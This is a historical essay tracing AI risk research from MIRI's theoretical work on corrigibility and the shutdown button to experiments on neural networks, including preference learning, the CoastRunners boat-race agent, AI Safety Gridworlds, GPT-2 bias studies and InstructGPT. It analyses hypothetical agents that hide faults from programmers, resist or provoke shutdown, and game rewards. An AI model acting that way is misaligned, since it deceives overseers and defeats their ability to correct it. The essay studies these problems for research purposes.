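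The remaining problems are corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, and value learning. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn one from examples, and Soares and Fallenstein thought an agent might learn human values in a similar way. They worried about what the examples would leave out. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them might also count smiling mechanical dolls as good. The agent would therefore have to notice questions its examples leave open and ask people about them.

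Value learning was the part of the agenda closest to machine learning, but Soares and Fallenstein did not train anything or report any measurements. They did cite a working program by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in which simple agents read each other's source code and could cooperate based on what they proved about each other.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked through the simplest kind of correction, a button that switches the agent off. MIRI had released the paper in October 2014 with the announcement *New paper* (2014). Its authors, who included Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted an agent that would:

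- shut down when somebody presses the button
- do nothing to prevent a press
- do nothing to cause one
- build other agents only if they also obey the button
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

Thornley, an Oxford philosopher who reduces the list to three conditions, considers this more an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to resist being shut down. They rejected the idea of penalising the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button, because it would still have a reason to resist and would look for methods that the penalties did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

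In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest utility on average. Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent simply works. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding its faults or raise it to 90% by misbehaving, but either takes effort and lowers the value of its work to 9.

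| Reward for shutting down | Simply work | Hide faults | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Only the middle reward makes the agent simply work. With no reward, simply working gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, and hiding faults gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the agent deceives its programmers. With a reward of 20, it does best by misbehaving until they switch it off.

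Soares and colleagues proved that there is always a reward low enough to produce the first failure and one high enough to produce the second. The agent will hide its faults if the reward is below

v − (p × c) / d

where v is the value of its work if it hides them (9), p is the chance that nobody presses the button if it simply works (0.5), c is the cost of hiding (1) and d is how much hiding raises the chance of no press (0.4). That gives 9 − 0.5 / 0.4 = 7.75. By a similar calculation, the agent will misbehave if the reward is above 10.25. A more skilful agent has a narrower safe range. If manipulation costs only 0.1, the reward must be between about 9.78 and 10.03.

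A fixed reward would also stop working whenever the agent's prospects changed. An agent that won the lottery would suddenly have much more to lose from a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way to adjust the reward automatically, called utility indifference. In the paper's version, the agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets its utility for shutting down plus a correction:

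correction = (expected normal utility without a press) − (expected shutdown utility with a press)

If the agent expects a utility of 10 when the shutdown button is not pressed and 3 from shutting down, a correction of 7 is added to the second figure, so it expects 10 either way. It will then shut down when told to, and will not give up any utility to make a button press more or less likely.

But the correction also removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower its normal utility from 10 to 9.99. If it leaves this feature out, a shutdown will leave the machines running, which has a shutdown utility of −1,000. The correction then becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent expects 10 without the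 feature and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the feature out.

The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility without a press is 10. The correction guarantees the same expected utility after a press, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing damage whenever the coin landed tails, so that the programmers would press the button.

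Soares and colleagues thought that a different decision theory might fix the problem with the coin, but that the one with the machinery would be harder to solve. They concluded that no solution yet existed. They also stressed that they did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent, and that the model was a small case for studying corrigibility.

### Why they worked without a system to study

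MIRI had for some time planned to begin with theory. In an October 2013 conversation published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of friendly AI on its own. His strategy was to bring together people who could map all the theoretical problems in the way, and to find the money to pay them.

Soares and Fallenstein gave several reasons for putting theory first. One was that they doubted tests could show that a very capable system was safe. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that produced a regular signal. One of its solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution, and they argued that a superintelligence would find many more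 unexpected ones.

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a description of the ideal that a practical general intelligence should approximate. Claude Shannon had given one for chess in 1950, when he described how an ideal player would search the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of such a search, programmers would have had little reason to trust any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that theory should come first when mistakes could cost lives.

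Finally, no superintelligence existed to work on. MIRI's researchers thought it would be difficult or impossible to start making real smarter-than-human systems safe without working designs, but that a better understanding of the abstract problems would help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. They chose problems that few others were studying and that people could not safely leave to a future AI, so they set aside computer vision and language processing, which an AI would have its own reasons to improve. Deep learning had already transformed computer vision and would soon transform language processing.

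When MIRI published the agenda, a reader on LessWrong identified a weak point in this argument. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable in thinking about the subject. Researchers in 2014 had prototypes of a sort, such as DeepMind's Atari players, and could have used them to look for tampering or resistance to interruption on a small scale. The lack of a superintelligence therefore does not explain why MIRI did no experiments at all.

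### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

A low opinion of neural networks probably contributed. In a blog post in November 2008, Yudkowsky mocked people who presented them as a revolutionary idea, and observed that the networks had gone 30 years without producing real AI. He added that this alone proved nothing about their future. He did not favour the main alternative either, programs based on formal logic, which he thought would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. According to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the post's message was that these were just two designs out of many.

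His low expectations were common at the time. Neural networks were good at reading handwritten digits in 2008, but few people saw how they could lead to general intelligence.

Yudkowsky also thought neural networks would be hard to make safe. In a chapter published the same year in a book on global catastrophic risks, he called them opaque because their users could not tell how they reached decisions, and he thought this would be hard to change. He feared researchers would develop powerful, mature techniques that could produce an AI but not a friendly one. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* retells a parable from this chapter, in which the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified the photographs correctly, but only because the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny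 ones. An AI that learned its goals from examples might learn the wrong goals in the same way.

Yudkowsky's chapter used Bill Hibbard's proposal to build AI with reinforcement learning as an example of technical failure. Before the chapter was published, Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky was confusing a general framework, which separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In their exchange, Yudkowsky said that what he would call reinforcement learning was not adequate for intelligence. Within ten years, DeepMind had combined reinforcement learning with deep networks to play Atari games and Go.

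### A lost bet or questions that come before any design

Some critics conclude from this record that MIRI bet against deep learning and lost. Its defenders on LessWrong reply that Yudkowsky was attacking a bad argument in his blog post, that a program will be intelligent because it resembles a brain, and that his main error was about timing. They add that he wrote approvingly of a robot controlled by a neural network. But this example supports the critics. The network had only about 20 neurons, each with its own equation, and its builders knew exactly how it worked, which suggests that Yudkowsky expected progress to come from designs that people understood in detail.

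The agenda gives more support to the view that MIRI was looking for questions that come before any design. Soares and Fallenstein explicitly allowed that poorly understood methods might produce smarter-than-human AI, but thought the resulting systems were unlikely to be aligned with human interests. They were betting that researchers could develop a theory before somebody built such a system, and that the builders would then use that theory. Deep learning made that bet much worse, because it allowed companies to make AI more capable without understanding it.

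The work was also probably less independent of design than this view requires. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem about risk scores, the results about the shutdown button hold however a system is built, provided that it maximises a known utility function. But the programmers of a neural network do not write its goals as a formula to which they could add a correction. They choose what to reward in training, and the network may learn something else, as in the parable of the tanks. The shutdown results still show why a capable agent with a mistaken goal might resist correction, but they are less useful for preventing this in a system whose goals nobody wrote down. Soares and colleagues themselves suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

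According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, MIRI under its earlier name aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself, and Yudkowsky's writing for it marked a shift towards decision theory and mathematics. If MIRI expected to build the first such system, its theoretical work was also preparation for its own design, and it had less need to study other people's neural networks.

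### The 2016 agenda

MIRI turned to machine learning in 2016, at least in its published research plans. Jessica Taylor (2016) and colleagues at the institute described eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Some concerned how to give a system the right objective, and others how to prevent large side effects and bad incentives when the objective is slightly wrong. Both aims came from the 2014 agenda, but Taylor and her colleagues now assumed that future AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. They noted that many of their topics already interested machine-learning researchers. Several of the topics also appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which other researchers published the same year.

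The new agenda proposed research but reported no experiments, so it does not count as work on neural networks. MIRI seems to have done little with it after Taylor left in 2017. The institute kept the earlier programme. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later version of that programme, gave it the name it still has, agent foundations.

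### Looking back in 2026

Agent foundations remained a small part of the field that MIRI had helped to start. In 2017 the grant-maker that had published the conversation with Yudkowsky gave $3.75 million to MIRI, nearly $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. One of the grant-maker's staff explained that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers and so would not attract many new people.

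Richard Ngo criticised this decision in his 2026 history of the field on LessWrong. He argued that MIRI's early insight into the risks was good evidence that it understood the problem, and that agent foundations is now the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He acknowledged his own interest, since he now works on agent foundations, but he had been dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that researchers had come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

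Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory Soares and Fallenstein had cited in their agenda, thought Ngo was too generous to MIRI. Dai recalled its plan to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team, and suggested that the plan was still in place in 2016. Ngo asked for evidence of that, and replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theoretical problems rather than spend large sums on systems that nobody understood.

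Another reader doubted that intelligence has simple laws, as physics does, and suspected that any theory of it would rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. His answer is a reason to keep looking for a theory, but not evidence that one exists. An early contributor to the research on agents that read each other's source code made a more damaging comment. He loved the field as mathematics and philosophy, but did not think it had much connection to the AI systems that companies were now building.

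Readers also returned to whether theory can come before engineering. One pointed out that steam engines were in use more than a century before thermodynamics, and that scientists needed working engines to measure. Another replied that James Watt's engine relied on Joseph Black's research into heat, but agreed that the science depended substantially on the engineering.

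## AI risk research reaches neural networks, 2016–2017

The first AI risk researchers to experiment on neural networks mostly worked at companies that built them. Some, like Paul Christiano, had become interested in AI risk through LessWrong, while others had trained networks for years before writing about safety. Contact between the two groups increased in 2015.

### The bridge of 2015

In January 2015, weeks after MIRI published its agenda, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute is a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. After the conference, it released an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. They included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, according to the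 institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Elon Musk was impressed that such people agreed, and offered $10 million for research.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the funding. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams, out of almost 300 applicants, would share about $7 million. Their projects covered law, policy and economics as well as computer science, so only some concerned machine learning. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reserved another $4 million for the areas that proved most promising.

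Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, had published an essay in June, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He discussed both near-future AI and systems that might one day outperform people at nearly everything. One part dealt with ordinary engineering, another with extraordinary engineering, and a third with near-term research that could serve long-term goals. Steinhardt was looking for problems that connected the two periods, whereas Soares and Fallenstein had looked for problems that people could study without any existing system.

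### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A year later, Steinhardt and Christiano joined four researchers from the laboratories to write a longer list of such problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Steinhardt was still at Stanford, and Christiano was at Berkeley, where one of the 2015 grants supported him. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research.

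The paper is about accidents, in which a system causes harm that its designers did not intend. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot covers its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every decision.
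- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The obvious remedies for the first problem are not enough. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else it might damage. The designer could instead penalise any change from how the room looked at the start, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still avoids that, but standing still can do harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

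Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for too much influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, roughly counts how many different outcomes an agent can bring about through its choices. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two outcomes, so it would hardly count as influence. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase at once to remove the option of smashing it later. These difficulties resemble those that MIRI found with the shutdown button, where each correction to the agent's goal created a new incentive. But *Concrete Problems* follows its analysis with a feasible experiment, such as training an agent to push a block through rooms full of vases and changing the layout every time.

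"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave deep learning as part of the reason for concern, citing the growing use of deep reinforcement learning, more complex agents and systems that act without human approval. It also warned that if a neural network judged a robot's performance, the robot might find inputs that fooled the network into giving a high score. Some of the authors had seen distributional shift while training speech recognition systems, which did badly on noisy recordings but remained confident in their transcripts.

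But the paper reported no experiments. Like the machine-learning agenda that MIRI published the same year, it was a plan for work on neural networks rather than the work itself, even though several of its authors trained networks for a living. The plan was better than MIRI's in one respect, because its proposed experiments used simulators that machine-learning researchers already had.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same issues at a more philosophical level and had not focused much on modern machine learning. They listed fairness as a related subject, cited *Fairness Through Awareness* and expected the two areas to overlap. Their 2016 paper illustrated its five problems mostly with a hypothetical robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of those problems to real uses of AI and looked for difficulties that the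 original framework did not cover.

### The boat race

By August 2016 Amodei was working with OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). That December, he and Jack Clark described an agent that OpenAI had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored higher than human players usually did.

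The blog post described reward hacking in a real neural network, so it meets the test for engagement with deep learning. But it was short, covered one agent in one game, and included no remedy. The first full study came six months later.

### Teaching an agent by comparing clips

Rewarding the wrong thing can produce unwanted behaviour, such as a boat that goes in circles. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the right reward, but people can recognise the behaviour they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a network to learn the reward from people's judgements. They cited Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and "Concrete Problems" among the sources of the concern that an AI's objectives might not match human values, which places the paper clearly in AI risk research.

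The method uses two kinds of deep network. One, the policy, chooses the agent's actions. The other, the reward predictor, estimates how much a person would like what the agent is doing. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulator, and the computer adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The computer picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declares them impossible to compare.
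3. The computer adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The third process needs a way to turn predicted rewards into a predicted choice. The researchers added up the predicted reward at every moment of each clip and used this formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two totals. Suppose the predictor assigns rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three moments of the first clip, a total of 2, and the second clip has a total of 1. Then e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the person chooses that clip, the computer changes the predictor's weights only slightly. If the person chooses the second clip, the computer makes a larger change, which lowers the predicted reward for behaviour like that in the first clip and raises it for behaviour like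 that in the second.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(R₁) turns it into 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))), the lender's formula with the difference in reward as the score. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

People sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%. The adjusted chance can never exceed 95%, so one careless answer does not drastically change the predictor.

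They also trained three reward predictors on different samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. The computer generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictors disagreed most. In its agenda, MIRI had asked for an agent that identifies which questions its examples leave open and puts them to people. This method was a crude version of that, and in some tasks the agent learned better when the computer picked the pairs at random.

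### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first test used eight simulated robotics tasks with existing reward formulas that the researchers could hide from the agent. They also removed less obvious clues, such as the simulation ending when the robot fell over. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. For comparison, a program answered according to the hidden formula.

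With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents that received the true reward throughout. People's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except in the task with a four-legged robot, where they were better. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to move. The evidence from human answers is weaker than the evidence from the program's, because each task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks.

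The second test used the seven Atari games that DeepMind's first player had learned in 2013, with 5,500 human comparisons for each game, and the results were more mixed. In Pong and Beam Rider, agents trained on 3,300 of the program's answers matched or came close to ordinary training on the score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a good deal but never caught up. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people could not finish the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat ordinary training with a similar algorithm. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes another car by luck, so it gets little reward to learn from, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

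The most useful results came from tasks with no known reward formula. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

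People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the experiments with human answers took between half an hour and five hours of people's time. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Earlier researchers had also trained agents from human comparisons, but on small tasks, often with features a programmer had chosen by hand. The advance was to make training from comparisons cheap enough for deep networks, which need thousands of hours of experience.

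In one experiment, the researchers used the program's answers but collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the goal, and the agent pursued that part to an extreme. Asking for new comparisons during training gave the predictor a chance to correct such mistakes. It is less clear that this would work on an agent that could deceive the people watching it, which no agent in these experiments could do.

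### Research models, built inside laboratories

All of this work used research models rather than deployed systems. The robots existed only in a physics simulator, and the game-playing agents had no users. Training these models in 2017 required no access to a company's customers or secrets.

The people who trained them were still mostly insiders. Christiano and Amodei were now at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. They used existing learning algorithms, one of which Schulman had developed, and OpenAI's free collection of simulated tasks. An Atari run cost about $60, including the human time, so money can hardly have kept researchers at MIRI from trying something similar. Experience of making deep reinforcement learning work was probably scarcer than money, and the laboratories had most of it. Fairness research had also reached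 deep networks through people who already knew the techniques.

The full study appeared in June 2017, more than four and a half years after AlexNet and 19 months after the first fairness papers on deep networks. Counting from the boat race instead would make the date six months earlier, which still puts AI risk researchers about a year behind fairness researchers.

If robustness counts as part of AI safety, then AI safety research on neural networks began before fairness research on them did. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, count it as a branch of the field, along with interpretability and reward learning. The most cited robustness papers, from 2014 and 2015, showed that tiny changes to a photograph could make a deep network misclassify it. In one case, a network classified a school bus as an ostrich. But this work came from deep-learning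 specialists who had found a strange flaw in their image classifiers, not from people worried about superintelligence, so it is weak evidence that AI risk researchers had turned to deep learning. Toner and Acharya also found that robustness research grew slowly until around 2017, when it sped up.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) turned eight safety problems into small simulated worlds, including several from "Concrete Problems" and one about whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Each world has a reward that the agent receives and a separate, hidden score for how well it does what the designers want. For example, an agent might earn full reward for reaching a goal but a lower hidden score if it does irreversible damage on the way. Leike and colleagues tested two recent deep reinforcement learning agents, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.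 Researchers could now test neural networks on a counterpart of the shutdown button problem, which MIRI had analysed with utility functions in 2014.

### Too much reinforcement learning?

The backflip, boat race and gridworld experiments all used reinforcement learning. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that AI safety researchers had made a mistake by spending a very large fraction of their resources on reinforcement learning until recently, which left too few people working on deep learning. By "deep learning" they meant networks, such as image classifiers and language models, that learn from fixed collections of data. Christiano's agents were also deep networks, so the criticism concerns which neural networks the community studied.

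They gave several reasons. Most machine-learning researchers worked on other things, so safety researchers who specialised in agents had a smaller audience. By their count, papers at the leading robotics conference received about a tenth as many citations as papers at the leading computer vision conference. Reinforcement learning was also hard to get working, which slowed safety research. Large models had already transformed work on language and vision but not reinforcement learning, and a similar transformation there could make existing safety methods useless.

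Hendrycks had been pressing for a wider approach for some time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new list of research problems, prompted partly by the arrival of very large models. Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written "Concrete Problems", also helped to write it. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks pointed out that the paper covered deep learning as well as reinforcement learning.

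The best argument for studying agents is that they were the closest available stand-in for the systems AI risk researchers feared. The argument about superintelligence concerns a system that pursues a goal and might resist being switched off, and an image classifier does neither. Amodei and colleagues had said in 2016 that some of the problems they described only make sense for reinforcement learning, and that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm. Studying agents also matched what many experts expected after AlphaGo, when OpenAI worked almost entirely on reinforcement learning. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that reinforcement learning looks highly relevant to advanced agents, but thought other networks were easier to make progress on.

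This reply is a better defense of the early experiments than of years of concentration on them. Side effects and unsafe exploration require an agent that acts, but distributional shift does not. Researchers could have studied it in any image classifier from 2012 onward. Hendrycks and Woodside's preference for diverse research seems reasonable here, though they gave no figures for how the community had divided its effort.

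Reinforcement learning has since returned to the centre of AI, in combination with language models. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, noted that OpenAI had reported using it for o1 and that it was reportedly a key part of o3 as well. The author had hoped that companies would keep to plain language modelling. So Hendrycks and Woodside were probably right to expect an upheaval, but some of the earlier safety work remained useful. For example, companies adapted learning from human comparisons to train chatbots.

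## Language models: both communities study the same systems

In September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, fairness researchers and AI risk researchers each released a study of it. The fairness study examined what the model wrote about different groups of people, and the AI risk study was on training it to write what people preferred. Both continued earlier work. Kai-Wei Chang, a co-author of the fairness study, had also co-written the 2016 paper on gender in word embeddings. The AI risk study came from a team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

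### Two studies of GPT-2

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 complete sentences. Five of their ten templates concerned jobs, such as "XYZ worked as", and five concerned respect, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person. They generated 6,000 continuations, with 500 about jobs and 500 about respect for each group.

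Existing software for judging the tone of a text missed much of what mattered. Two popular programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues defined "regard", which measures how a text makes readers think of the group it mentions. Three people judged each of 360 texts with the group's name hidden, so that they could not favour one group. The researchers then trained a neural network on 212 of these texts and used it to score the rest of GPT-2's output. The network was right about 79% of the time on the texts kept for testing, but there were only 30 of them, so a single text could change that figure by more than three percentage points.

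The network classified text about Black people as negative more often than text about White people, and text about gay people more often than text about straight people, whether the sentence concerned jobs or respect. GPT-2's text was more negative about women in sentences about jobs, where "prostitute" came up often, but more negative about men in sentences about respect. An older language model from Google showed less bias overall.

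A follow-up, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), compared the jobs GPT-2 assigned to men and women with American employment data. GPT-2 described many women as maids or secretaries and few as plumbers, but in some cases its split was closer to equal than the real one. It exaggerated some other associations, for example by describing 4% of Buddhist men as monks. As with word embeddings, a model that reproduces the real proportions is accurate by one standard and biased by another, and Sheng and colleagues' test does not show which standard to use.

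In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 with the method that had taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Paid labellers read a passage and chose the best of four continuations. The researchers trained a network to predict these choices, and trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the network scored highly.

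A language model trained this way can drift into text that scores well but is no longer language. Without any safeguard, one model trained to be cheerful produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the predicted score, π is the probability that the adjusted model writes the text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In one task β was 0.1. If the adjusted model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some text, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.9, or about 0.7. If it is a million times as likely, the penalty is about 1.4. An extra point of predicted score would therefore outweigh the first penalty but not the second.

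After the model was adjusted using 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. For summaries, the adjustment took 60,000 choices, and labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Strangely, they slightly preferred the summaries of a program that copied the first three sentences to the model's.

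Ziegler and colleagues' model learned to copy because the labellers rewarded copying, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. In its news summaries, 98% of the sentences came whole from the article. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 and found that 29 were true to the article, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

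A programming error caused a worse failure. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers liked least. It also reversed the penalty, which kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

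Both teams studied GPT-2, a research model that anyone could download, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Sheng and colleagues were concerned that translation systems, dialogue systems and other software built with language models could inherit the models' biases. Ziegler and colleagues thought that people would need ordinary language to explain complex goals to AI systems, and that methods for supervising more capable future systems would depend on it.

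The two communities began studying GPT-2 at about the same time, although their first work on deep networks had been a year or more apart. Fairness researchers had still started slightly earlier on language software in general, since Sheng and colleagues could cite 2018 studies of bias in machine translation and dialogue systems.

### The case against size, and InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at FAccT in March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru had co-written *Gender Shades*. Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of research on the risks of fast-growing language models, according to UW News, the university's news service.

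In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues argued that huge collections of web text overrepresent dominant viewpoints and encode biases that could harm marginalised people. Developers who gather more text without adequately recording what it contains also build up what the paper called "documentation debt". The paper advised developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, to select and document their data carefully, and to support research that does not depend on bigger models. It drew on existing research and reported no new measurements.

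The paper also became famous because Google fired Gebru, who co-directed an ethics team there. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, the company fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it.

A year later, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, Jan Leike and John Schulman described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

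1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these examples.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, which made comparisons much cheaper to collect. A second network learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 more prompts and learned to earn a high predicted score, with a penalty like the one that Ziegler and colleagues used.

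The largest InstructGPT had as many weights as GPT-3, but the results varied with what Ouyang and colleagues measured:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' preference | Preferred 85% of the time |
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarising | 21%, down from 41% |
| Toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

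One plausible reason for the last result is that contractors compared answers to one prompt at a time. A single story about a female nurse doesn't show whether a model stereotypes women. Sheng and colleagues needed 500 continuations for each group in each context to see a difference between groups, and a ranking of nine answers to the same prompt doesn't compare groups.

The results partly support Bender and colleagues' argument against larger models. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, so careful training made up for the difference in size. But the same training also improved the largest model, so a company that could afford both had no reason to stop at the small one.

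Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. Many of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, rather than from finished products. The researchers also acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

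Ouyang's team shared no authors with Bender's or Sheng's, but it drew on both of their papers. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" among its sources on the harms of language models, and took its tests for toxicity and bias from other researchers' work on those harms. By 2022, AI risk researchers were measuring some of the same things as fairness researchers.

### Models with hundreds of millions of users

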